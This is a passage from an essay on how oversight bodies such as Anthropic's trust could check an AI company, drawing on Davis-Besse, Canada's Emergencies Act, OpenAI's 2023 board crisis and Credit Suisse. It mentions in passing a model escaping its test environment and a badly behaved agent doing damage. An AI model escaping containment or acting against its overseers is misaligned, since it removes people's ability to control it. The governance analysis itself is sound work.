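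The directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum told VermontBiz, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The agreement gives Magnum some support, because it requires directors to follow the owner's code of conduct. But it sets no limit on how long independent directors may serve, and a promise not to remove directors would offer them little protection if the owner could write a new rule that made them ineligible.

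The directors may never get a full ruling on that. *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026. He found that the agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and claim some missed payments.

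Five days after the ruling, the company announced three new independent directors, who had worked on civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). It also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen argued that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that they gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

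Magnum then attacked the former chair's standing. In a filing of 4 September, it accused Mittal of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a non-profit she founded. Her lawyers called this an attempt to intimidate her for supporting Palestinian rights and said that Unilever had once denounced similar allegations as slander, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has decided who is right. But a board that chooses its own members cannot easily answer a charge of favouring friends, because nobody outside it has checked its choices.

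At the start of December the litigation was continuing, and the foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that Magnum called this account a "mischaracterization". The directors had kept the support of both founders and many campaigners, but those supporters could not vote on the bylaws or restore the funding. Customers kept buying the ice cream, and the brand's sales grew by more than 9 per cent in the third quarter.

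*When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (Daily Journal, April 2026) described corporate lawyers asking whether the structure "was ever built to last". It lasted about 25 years, longer than most such promises, but mainly while the owner was content to honour it. Anthropic's trust has a better legal position because its power to elect directors is in the company's charter and the trustees can go to court themselves. A similar struggle would most likely arise over the employee vote on the designated seat. Such an arrangement should also forbid the overseen party from adding eligibility rules without the holder's consent.

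### Who should choose the trustees

When trustees choose their successors, neither the company nor a government can pack the body with its friends. But outsiders have little reason to trust people they had no part in selecting, and a small group tends to pick people it already knows. After three or four rounds, every member may have been chosen by former colleagues.

Publicly appointed trustees have a much better answer when asked who put them there. A president nominates the governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, and the Senate confirms them after public hearings. But a government may want things from an AI company that have nothing to do with safety. The administration that threatened Anthropic in February 2026 over the military use of its models might have appointed trustees who would give it what it wanted.

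A mixed method seems better than either. Bodies with no stake in the company, such as national academies of science and bar associations, could each nominate several people, and the existing trustees could choose from them and publish their reasons. The nominating bodies would have no say after that. Trustees could then show that somebody other than their friends thought them suitable, though they would still lack the standing of elected officials. Leading AI researchers without conflicts of interest would still be hard to find, so the nominating bodies would need permission to propose people who agree to give up their shares.

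### Which rules to publish

Until Anthropic published its trust agreement, outsiders could not judge the terms, and in a crisis employees would have had to take the trustees' word for their authority. Australia had a milder form of this problem in 1975. Its constitution was public, but the conventions governing its use were unwritten, so each side could find an eminent lawyer to support its position.

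A trust should keep only its detailed thresholds private, because a company that knows exactly which test result will set off an inquiry can train a model to score just below it. The trust should publish its rules on who may act, by what vote, for what general reasons and for how long, since a company cannot game these in the same way. An outside auditor should confirm that the private thresholds exist and have not changed during a dispute.

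### How secure the trustees should be

Trustees will be slow to confront a company that can remove them, or will do so without warning, as Kerr did, but those whom nobody can remove may become idle, eccentric or corrupt. If even part of what Magnum alleges about Mittal were true, an owner with no lawful way to deal with it would have had a real grievance.

It should be possible to remove a trustee for serious misconduct, but someone other than the company being overseen has to decide. The company could bring evidence to a court or an arbitrator, and the trustee would stay in office until the ruling unless the judge ordered otherwise. An unpopular decision or a public disagreement with management would not count as misconduct.

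Fixed terms limit the damage from a poor choice without anyone having to prove a fault. With a single, non-renewable term of six or seven years, a trustee doesn't have to please anyone to be reappointed. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide on renewal. This protects them fairly well from the company, but on a four-member body, a lone dissenter who keeps raising an unwelcome concern may need the votes of colleagues who are tired of hearing it.

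### The objection that nobody elected them

A more basic objection, even to well-chosen trustees, is that four or five private citizens should not decide for everyone whether to delay a technology that more than a billion people use. Some of the people affected may be waiting for a medical discovery that the delayed model would have made.

One reply is that the public does not decide these matters now. If the trustees do nothing, the company's executives and large stockholders decide, and they are unelected too. The trustees therefore add a check on private power without taking a vote away from anyone. This argument is persuasive when the trustees only block something temporarily. It is less persuasive when they install a new chief executive who changes the company for years, because they have then replaced one unelected choice with another.

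The reply also gets weaker as governments create their own regulators. If a public agency had examined a model and approved it, trustees who blocked it would have to explain why their judgment should prevail. They might have a good reason, such as evidence the agency had not seen, but then they should share it with the agency.

The best way to reduce the objection is to use the power to return a decision to somebody more accountable. Kerr's conduct is easiest to defend on this point, since his intervention led to an election within weeks. Trustees cannot call an election, but they can order a 60-day delay, hand their evidence to a regulator and let the delay lapse if the regulator sees no reason to extend it. That would not work where no regulator has the legal power to act, as is still true for most of what an American AI company does inside its own laboratories. In those cases, trustees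 will sometimes have to make a lasting decision themselves, and acceptance of that decision will have to depend more on later review.

### Canada's Emergencies Act: one decision, conflicting reviews

In 1988 Canada replaced its War Measures Act with the Emergencies Act, which sets stricter conditions and requires a public inquiry after every use. No government used the new law for 34 years. In early 2022 hundreds of vehicles blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks in a protest that began over Covid-19 restrictions, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. It banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze the assets of people involved. Police cleared the Ottawa blockade within a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

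The inquiry began that April under Paul Rouleau, a judge of Ontario's appeal court. Over seven months his commission reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*. The commission held public hearings for about six weeks in October and November, and Trudeau testified. In its report of 17 February 2023, it found that the government had met the legal threshold, and it made 56 recommendations.

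Rouleau reached this finding "with reluctance", CTV News reported in *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*. He did not think the factual basis was overwhelming and accepted that "reasonable & informed people could reach a different conclusion", as quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023).

In January 2024 Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency that justified using the Emergencies Act. On 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously agreed. They held that the decision to use the Act was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority, and that the measures had breached the rights to free expression and to protection against unreasonable searches. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 22 October to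 hear the government's appeal. More than four and a half years after the government used the Act, the courts have not finally settled whether doing so was lawful.

The appeal judges relied heavily on the wording of the Act, which requires a threat of serious violence for this kind of emergency. They decided that economic damage from a blockade did not qualify, and they found little evidence of violence apart from a cache of weapons police had seized near the border at Coutts, Alberta. Police had also dismantled most of the blockades under existing laws.

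The government's paperwork further weakened its case. The intelligence service had advised that there was no threat to national security as defined in its own statute, and the Act uses the same definition. Ministers were free to disagree, but the memo to Trudeau recommending the emergency said that a more detailed threat assessment would come separately, and nobody ever wrote one. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) explains that the court also refused to credit arguments the government made only afterwards, such as its reasons why soldiers could not have helped the police. Its author had assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, but the passages he quotes from the judgment support his account of this point.

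Rouleau's inquiry and the courts gave opposite answers, but to slightly different questions. The commission, which had a much fuller record, looked at how the danger appeared to ministers as events unfolded. The judges asked whether the reasons and evidence met the statute's terms. A lawyer quoted in National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* suggested that the court may have given too little weight to the difficulty of prediction. That is a fair worry, since feared events that did not happen look unlikely in hindsight. But the difficulty of prediction does not explain the missing assessment, which officials could have requested during the two weeks before the declaration.

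The inquiry at first helped the Canadian government's standing. A respected judge who had questioned ministers in public agreed with them, and his visible doubts probably made the finding more believable to people who disliked Trudeau. But evidence from the inquiry also went before the courts and helped the challengers. A holder that agrees to a thorough review has to accept this risk. Having no inquiry would have been worse for the government, because the court case would have gone ahead anyway and the public would have had no independent account for nearly two years.

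The rulings may also make the power harder to use. The government has told the Supreme Court that the lower courts' reasoning neuters the Act. If the rulings stand, a future cabinet will at least know it needs evidence of serious violence and a written assessment, and Parliament can widen the definition if it thinks economic damage should count. British ministers in 2020 had no such rulings, and the uncertainty put them off using their own law.

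### What an AI body should publish after acting

Canada's Act required the government to give Parliament its reasons within seven sitting days, and the inquiry to report within 360 days of the emergency's end. An AI trust or safety committee could adopt a similar timetable, with a shorter first deadline.

| Deadline | What the body publishes |
|---|---|
| Two days | What it decided and under which rule; the trigger and the main evidence for it; how members voted; what warning it gave; when the measure ends and who decides next |
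| Three months | The fuller evidence, including advice against acting; everyone it consulted; the alternatives it rejected; any dissent; a description of what it is withholding and why |
| One year | An independent reviewer's report, the body's reply, and any changes to its rules or membership |

The two-day deadline is short because others will explain the decision if the body does not. A company listed in the United States generally has to report a director's removal within four business days, after which investors would be reading management's version. Early reasons also matter in court, as Canada's government found. The reasons should be brief and candid about doubt. A trust that claims certainty and revises its account days later will lose more standing than one that admits from the start that a key log is missing.

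The three-month report should name the people consulted, because keeping their names secret does lasting damage. Kerr published his reasons on the day of the dismissal, but Australians didn't learn about Mason until 37 years later or read the palace letters until 45 years later. Each disclosure restarted the argument about whether Kerr had acted fairly. A body that lists its advisers early will face some criticism at the time, but it will avoid restarting the argument with a later disclosure.

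Some evidence will be too dangerous to publish, such as how a model escaped its test environment. The body can give such evidence to the reviewer and the relevant government agency, and say publicly that it has done so. The company should be able to ask for redactions to protect trade secrets, but the reviewer should decide on them, since the company has an interest in how the body's decision looks.

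Neither the body nor the company should choose the reviewer alone. While relations are good, they could agree on a retired judge and a substitute, and arrange a technical assistant and a budget. The rules should require the reviewer to judge separately whether the trigger had occurred, on the evidence available at the time, and whether acting was wise. A trust might have been entitled to dismiss a director but unwise to do so, and readers of the report should be able to tell whether a criticism concerns its entitlement or its judgment.

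## Deciding and acting under pressure

A holder that receives a serious warning may have only days to decide how to respond. The overseen party will be arguing against intervention, some of the evidence will be missing, and the holder's members will be tired. People in this position tend to skip steps that don't seem urgent, such as keeping a record or arranging who will run the company afterwards, and skipping them can cause the most trouble later. A holder can guard against this by agreeing on a sequence of steps before any warning arrives.

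### A procedure in eight steps

1. Confirm the trigger. Two members separately compare the evidence with the wording of the rule and write down which condition they think it meets. If they disagree, the holder asks more questions before it does anything stronger.
2. Preserve the evidence. The holder tells the company in writing to keep the relevant logs, messages and copies of the model, and an outside evaluator takes its own copies. This should happen before the company learns how much the holder knows, because automatic systems delete old logs and a nervous manager might delete newer ones.
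3. Hear the overseen party. The company gets a day or two to answer the specific allegation, with documents. A named executive signs the answer, so that somebody is responsible if it is false.
4. Obtain independent advice from a lawyer and a technical expert who do not work for the company. They should see the company's answer as well as the allegation.
5. Choose the least drastic action that would be sufficient. Starting with the mildest option, the members ask whether it would prevent the harm if the danger is real, and they stop at the first one that would.
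6. Prepare the next day's management and messages. The holder decides who will be in charge, gets that person's agreement, finds out who controls the computers and the bank accounts, and drafts what employees, investors and regulators will hear.
7. Act. One person delivers the signed order, and another checks that it has taken effect, for example that the training run has actually stopped.
8. Record the reasons. Somebody takes notes from the first day, and the members sign a statement of their reasons before they know how things will turn out.

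If harm is imminent, the holder can impose a short freeze after the second step and complete the remaining steps during it. A freeze also helps when the holder fears that the people it needs to hear from will use the time to organise against it.

### How likely the danger has to be

Let *C* be the cost of acting and *H* the harm that acting would avert if the danger is real. If the danger has probability *p*, acting averts an expected loss of *p* × *H*, so the holder should act when

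*p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose that pausing a model would cost $200 million, and that the suspected fault could cause a loss of $10 billion. The pause is justified if the loss is more than 2 per cent likely. Many people would find that threshold surprisingly low because they are used to asking whether a claim is probably true. But a holder that waited until it was 50 per cent sure could accept an expected loss of almost $5 billion to save $200 million.

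More expensive actions need better evidence. If replacing the company's leadership would cost $3 billion, it is justified only when the alarm is at least 30 per cent likely to be real. In the earlier example of false alarms, about 15 per cent of first alarms were real, rising to about 77 per cent among those confirmed by an outside test. A first alarm would therefore justify the pause but not replacing the leadership. A confirmed alarm would justify either, though there would be no reason to replace anyone if the pause was enough.

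Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that the action will work. If a pause has only an even chance of preventing the harm, perhaps because someone may already have copied the model, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

It also ignores what a mistake does to the holder's credibility. Let *K* be the value of the credibility that the holder loses if it acts and there was no danger. It pays *K* only when the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, so it should now act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*. Rearranged, that is

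*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*H* + *K*)

If *K* is $1 billion, the threshold for the pause rises from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. Ignoring a real danger also damages credibility, but counting that damage as another $1 billion lowers the threshold only to 10 per cent. Nobody can measure *K* well, and a timid holder can always choose a figure large enough to excuse doing nothing, so the holder should settle on a rough figure in advance. *K* is smaller for a brief pause that the holder explains honestly than for a dismissal.

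The choice is often between acting now and testing again first. Suppose the first alarm has a 15 per cent chance of being real and a three-day test would settle the matter. Waiting saves the $200 million in the 85 per cent of cases where nothing is wrong, worth $170 million on average. It loses $10 billion if the danger is real and the harm occurs during those three days. The holder should wait unless a danger, if real, has more than roughly a one in nine chance of causing the harm in that time. This assumes a perfect test. If the test sometimes misses real dangers, it may be better to pause first and test during the pause.

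The formula is least useful for the worst dangers. If *H* is the death of everyone, almost any *C* is small by comparison, and the holder would have to act on every report of such a danger, however weak the evidence. The holder therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence, such as an observation that two independent people have checked. *C* has to include both the company's lost revenue and the benefits that other people lose, such as a treatment that arrives later.

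### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order an operating plant to shut down but very rarely does. In November 2001 it came within days of doing so at Davis-Besse, a plant in northern Ohio.

Earlier that year, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks around some of the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could blow the nozzle out and the cooling water could escape. In August the NRC wrote to the owners of every reactor of this general type, asking those with the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of March 2002. Operators had already found cracks in all six other reactors from the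 same manufacturer.

The NRC's inspector general investigated what happened next and reported in December 2002. The report, attached in full to Arora's message *Davis-Besse* (2013), describes how NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, which the agency's lawyers and senior managers approved. On 21 November the draft went to the commissioners, with notice that the staff intended to issue it after at least five working days.

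On 27 November a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, said the order was with the commissioners, and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. That afternoon the company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and have an operator ready to start the emergency cooling.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day to discuss the offer, and the manager in charge took two votes. In the first, three people voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle blowout or other serious event was unlikely before 16 February. The head of the reactor office then spoke to the three dissenters, who did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order.

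The NRC could act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, but in the second vote people answered the easier question of whether an accident was unlikely over eleven weeks. An accident can be unlikely over that period and still be far too likely for a nuclear reactor, so people who doubted the plant's safety could honestly join the unanimous vote.

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February as agreed. On 7 March, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the company discovered that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, remained at the bottom of the hole, and it had begun to bulge. The plant stayed closed for two years.

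### What went wrong with the proof

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" before it would shut down a plant, and many of the staff had told investigators that they would not act without such proof. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the agency could get the proof only by inspecting the reactor, which required a shutdown. The holder of an oversight power in this position has to act on evidence from similar cases, which was strong here. All six comparable reactors had cracks, and FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles.

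The staff did estimate the risk. They put the chance of a nozzle failure at 1 in 50 a year and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor's core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, which the agency converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. (Simply dividing by time gives nearer 1 in 140,000.)

To apply the threshold here, suppose that closing seven weeks earlier would have cost $30 million and that a damaged core would have done $100 billion of harm. On those invented figures, the NRC should have ordered the shutdown if the risk was above about 1 in 3,300. Its estimate was about sixty times lower, so the formula would have supported waiting. But the estimate left out corrosion, and GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown it was too uncertain to rely on. In 2004 the NRC put the chance of core damage in the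 plant's last year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 1 in 1,200 for seven weeks, well above the threshold.

That later estimate took account of the hole, which the staff did not know about in 2001. In his reply to the inspector general, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision on cracks by corrosion discovered later. He pointed out that the cracks were within the range his staff had predicted, and that the August letter had always allowed owners to argue for a later date. He also denied that the agency required absolute proof, and said it would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay.

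Meserve's complaint about hindsight is partly fair. The inspector general did not show that the staff's judgment about the cracks was wrong, and the draft order got the plant shut six weeks earlier than its owner wanted. But GAO's consultants argued that the staff should have expected corrosion, because it had happened at French plants and test results were widely available. NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen acid deposits on the lid without recognising what they meant. Meserve described the legal standard correctly, but that does not show his staff applied it, since many of them had described a different one to investigators.

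FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. Good Jobs First records that the company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC when arguing that the plant could safely run past December. NRC staff had noticed that the company's photographs of the lid were too poor to support its case, but they had no independent inspection to use instead. A holder of oversight powers should therefore hear from the overseen party before taking outside advice, so that the advisers can check what it says.

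Two smaller mistakes made the decision harder. The staff had picked 31 December to give owners time to book scarce equipment and specialists. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe in early January, the staff had no good answer, and defending the date distracted them from the plant's condition. They could have said that any deadline is partly arbitrary and that each extra week added risk. Officials also worried about defending an order in court, but a telephone call may have been enough, because FirstEnergy's president had told the agency that the plant would close voluntarily before the end of December if the staff remained unconvinced.

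Nobody kept a list of who attended the meeting on 28 November or how they voted. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy a written rationale until December 2002, a year late. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and should have made sure both sides understood the promised measures. The NRC had thought one operator's only job would be to stand ready to start the emergency cooling, but the company had meant to add this to somebody's other duties. A written record of the offer would probably have exposed the misunderstanding before the vote.

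### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors took the most drastic step available to them without a full inquiry. This mistake was nearly the opposite of the NRC's, which was not issuing a well-supported order.

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Two of them, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, had their own jobs at stake. The other four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At a video meeting on Friday 17 November, these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit in protest (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024).

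The directors had grounds for concern. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Senior executives had also complained to them about his conduct.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about how the board got much of its evidence. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. Most of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the most serious claims with the people they concerned. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would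 find a way to make the problem go away. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

The board had time to check the evidence and could have used the memo to start an inquiry. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Murati and the other executives within two or three weeks and collected the original messages. Some of the allegations might have proved wrong, and the directors could have described the rest in public. Disappearing messages are a poor way to preserve evidence for a decision that others are bound to challenge.

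### The five days after the dismissal

The board had prepared almost nobody for Altman's removal. It told Murati the evening before that she would be interim chief executive, and it told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, only shortly before the announcement. Employees and other investors learned of it from the public statement, in which the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no example.

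Staff asked for an explanation at meetings that afternoon and over the weekend, but the directors would not give one. On Saturday the chief operating officer told employees that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices, which ruled out most of the explanations that might have persuaded them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might fall through if Altman left.

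Murati soon tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

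Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He thought the process was rushed because the board lacked experience. He also said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its executives run the combined company. Whatever the merits of that idea, a board should choose new management before it removes the existing one.

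OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review found that the directors had acted within their authority, but on a shortened timetable, and that they had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had also not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

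The review's summary should carry some weight, because its criticisms of the procedure match what Sutskever later said under oath. It is weaker evidence on whether Altman deserved to be removed, because the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal to reinstate him, and OpenAI never published the full report. The summary's conclusion that his conduct did not require removal also leaves open whether a reasonable board could have chosen to remove him.

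The old board's best defence is that a warning would have let Altman organise resistance sooner, and it probably would have, since he did so within a weekend without one. But secrecy protected the directors only until the announcement, and they had nothing ready for the hours after it. They could have put Altman on paid leave for 30 days, named an outside investigator the same day and promised to report the findings. Employees might still have objected, but to a temporary measure with an end date. Some would have waited for the report, and the board could have reversed the measure without losing everything. If the directors wanted an immediate dismissal, they needed a successor who would stand by the decision, Microsoft's agreement to keep supplying computing power, and at least one example they could disclose to justify it.

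### Credit Suisse and the plan that nobody used

Swiss authorities were much better prepared in March 2023, but they still set their plan aside. Clients had been losing trust in Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, after years of scandals and losses, and depositors had withdrawn 138 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States on 10 March, investors looked for other weak banks. On 15 March the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and the share price collapsed. Overnight, the central bank gave Credit Suisse access to 50 billion francs, but withdrawals continued. The government wanted a solution before Asian markets opened on Monday 20 March.

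FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution plan ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders, written off about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds and turned roughly 57 billion francs of other bonds into shares. The bank would have opened on Monday with new capital and the same depositors. Foreign regulators had helped prepare the plan, and their leaders had been meeting to rehearse bank failures since 2014.

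The government arranged a takeover by UBS, the largest Swiss bank, which paid about 3 billion francs in its own shares. UBS would bear the first 5 billion francs of losses, and the state guaranteed up to 9 billion more. The central bank also offered large amounts of additional credit. The government used emergency law to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. FINMA wrote off the 16 billion francs of risky bonds, although shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, kept some of their investment.

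The case for the merger rests on what might have happened on Monday without it. No country had ever put a bank of that size and international reach through resolution. Bondholders around the world would have lost money in a week when other banks were already under suspicion, and American securities law might have complicated the conversion of bonds into shares. New capital might not have persuaded wealthy clients to leave their money in a bank with the same name. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. The panic subsided once UBS, which clients trusted, was in charge. UBS gave up the state guarantees in August without having drawn on them, and taxpayers profited from the fees.

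One objection to merging Credit Suisse into UBS is that Switzerland already had a plan for resolving Credit Suisse. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the major financial regulators, concluded in October 2023 that resolution had been a workable alternative. Governments had spent over a decade building such plans to avoid supporting giant banks with public money. If Switzerland would not use one for a bank that had been visibly failing for months, investors have reason to doubt that any government will. The merger also left Switzerland with a single bank whose balance sheet is larger than the country's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to rescue it. Nor did the merger avoid legal trouble. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had unlawfully written off Credit Suisse bonds, and FINMA appealed.

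The merger was probably the better choice that weekend. The threshold applies to a remedy as well as to the original danger, and even a small chance that resolution would bring down other banks could outweigh the cost of the guarantees. Unlike OpenAI's board, the authorities could also tell the public what would happen next. By Sunday evening they had settled who would own the bank, who would lend to it and that its branches would open as usual.

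But the merger was possible only because UBS could buy Credit Suisse, so the Swiss have to make resolution usable before UBS itself gets into trouble. They have to find out which parts of the plan the decision-makers did not trust and fix them. An AI trust could discover the same problem by asking its members whether they would really sign the order in their files and, if not, what they would want changed first.

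### A time budget for a 14-day wait

Each of these holders had some time before deciding, but none had set aside a fixed period for an overseer's work. Anthropic has now created a short one, though for a different purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies and governments should slow down enough to steer AI development safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

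Could Anthropic's trust discover a serious problem with the new model and act on it before the wait ends? The trust can act through the directors it chooses, so the last step below might be a board decision to extend the wait. The durations are illustrative.

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: evaluators test the finished model and find the problem | 3 | 3 |
| Notice: the warning reaches the trustees | 2 | 5 |
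| Convening: the trustees assemble a quorum | 1 | 6 |
| Briefing: they hear the company and take independent advice | 3 | 9 |
| Deliberation: they choose an action and prepare for the next day | 2 | 11 |
| Execution: somebody signs the order and checks that it has taken effect | 1 | 12 |

The procedure takes 12 days, which leaves two days to spare. If notice comes three days late, the procedure takes 15 days, and researchers can start using the model a day before the trustees' decision takes effect.

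Notice is only one of six steps that could slip. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of taking three days longer than planned, independently of the others. The chance that none slips is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so the trustees would miss the deadline roughly three times in four. Even if each step slipped only 5 per cent of the time, they would miss it about one time in four. A plan that only just meets the deadline will therefore usually fail unless the people involved are extremely reliable.

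The trustees can shorten the schedule. If evaluators test versions of the model while it is still training, they may find the problem before the 14 days begin. Evaluators can also notify the trustees directly on the day they find something, which saves most of the two days allowed for notice. Because the company knows roughly when training will end, the trustees can book a meeting for the sixth day of every waiting period and cancel it if there is nothing to discuss. These changes might save four or five days, which is not enough for a thorough outside study such as METR's eleven-week assessment of research speed.

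Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days might be long enough, because a 12-day procedure would leave 48 to 78 days for delays, an outside test and a second hearing.

Critics have mostly judged the wait by how much it slows AI development. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might lead to an AI that nobody can control. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, so he considers them hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is somewhat more favourable. His group of forecasters estimates that 14-day waits, if Anthropic kept them up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but like Häggström's calculation,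 they suggest that the present wait adds little delay overall.

A wait that gains little time overall can still be useful to an overseer, because it gives the overseer a chance to object before the company relies on a new model. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. But the wait covers only capabilities research. During those 14 days, Anthropic can use the model for other internal work, where a badly behaved agent could do damage. Amodei also described the wait as an experiment, so the company can presumably shorten or abandon it.

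Anthropic has voluntarily delayed work for longer than 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and trustees should expect to hear the same argument against any extension they want. The argument is a reasonable one about *C*, and trustees should ask for an estimate in dollars or weeks of lost lead that they can compare with *H*.

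The trustees' most useful protection would be a rule that extends the wait once they give written notice of a specific concern. The wait would continue until they decided, up to a fixed limit of perhaps 30 more days, so that they couldn't hold up research indefinitely by never deciding. Under this rule, they would have to complete only detection, notice and convening within the original 14 days. Those steps take six days in the table, so even two three-day delays would leave two days to spare.

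## Testing whether a body is ready

An oversight body that has never used its main power has no results to judge. An auditor, legislator or journalist can still learn a lot about whether it could act, mostly by asking for documents that exist only if the body has prepared. Interviews are less useful, because nearly every trustee will say, and most will believe, that they would act if they had to.

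### The readiness checklist

An auditor can request evidence of a body's information, competence and standing. The checklist adds a fourth heading, means, for the documents, money and people needed to carry out a decision, because a body can be well informed, skilled and respected and still have nobody ready to run the company right away.

| Condition | What to ask for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
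| Information | The last bad news that reached the body without its asking, with the date | It is a year old, or it came from the press |
| Information | A list of documents the body requested and did not get | There is no list, or the body has requested nothing |
| Competence | Every vacancy in the past three years and how long it lasted | Seats stayed empty for months and no deadline applied |
| Competence | Hours that members and the body's own staff worked last quarter | The only staff are on loan from the company |
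| Competence | Reports of the last two exercises and the state of the repairs | Nobody wrote a report, or the report lists no faults |
| Standing | The published rules, and any private agreement that changes them | A side agreement limits whom the body may appoint |
| Standing | Each member's financial and personal ties to the company | Members declared them once, on joining |
| Standing | The people who would have to carry out an order, and whether they have agreed to | Nobody has asked them |
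| Means | Draft orders, notices and court papers, ready to sign | They predate the current charter |
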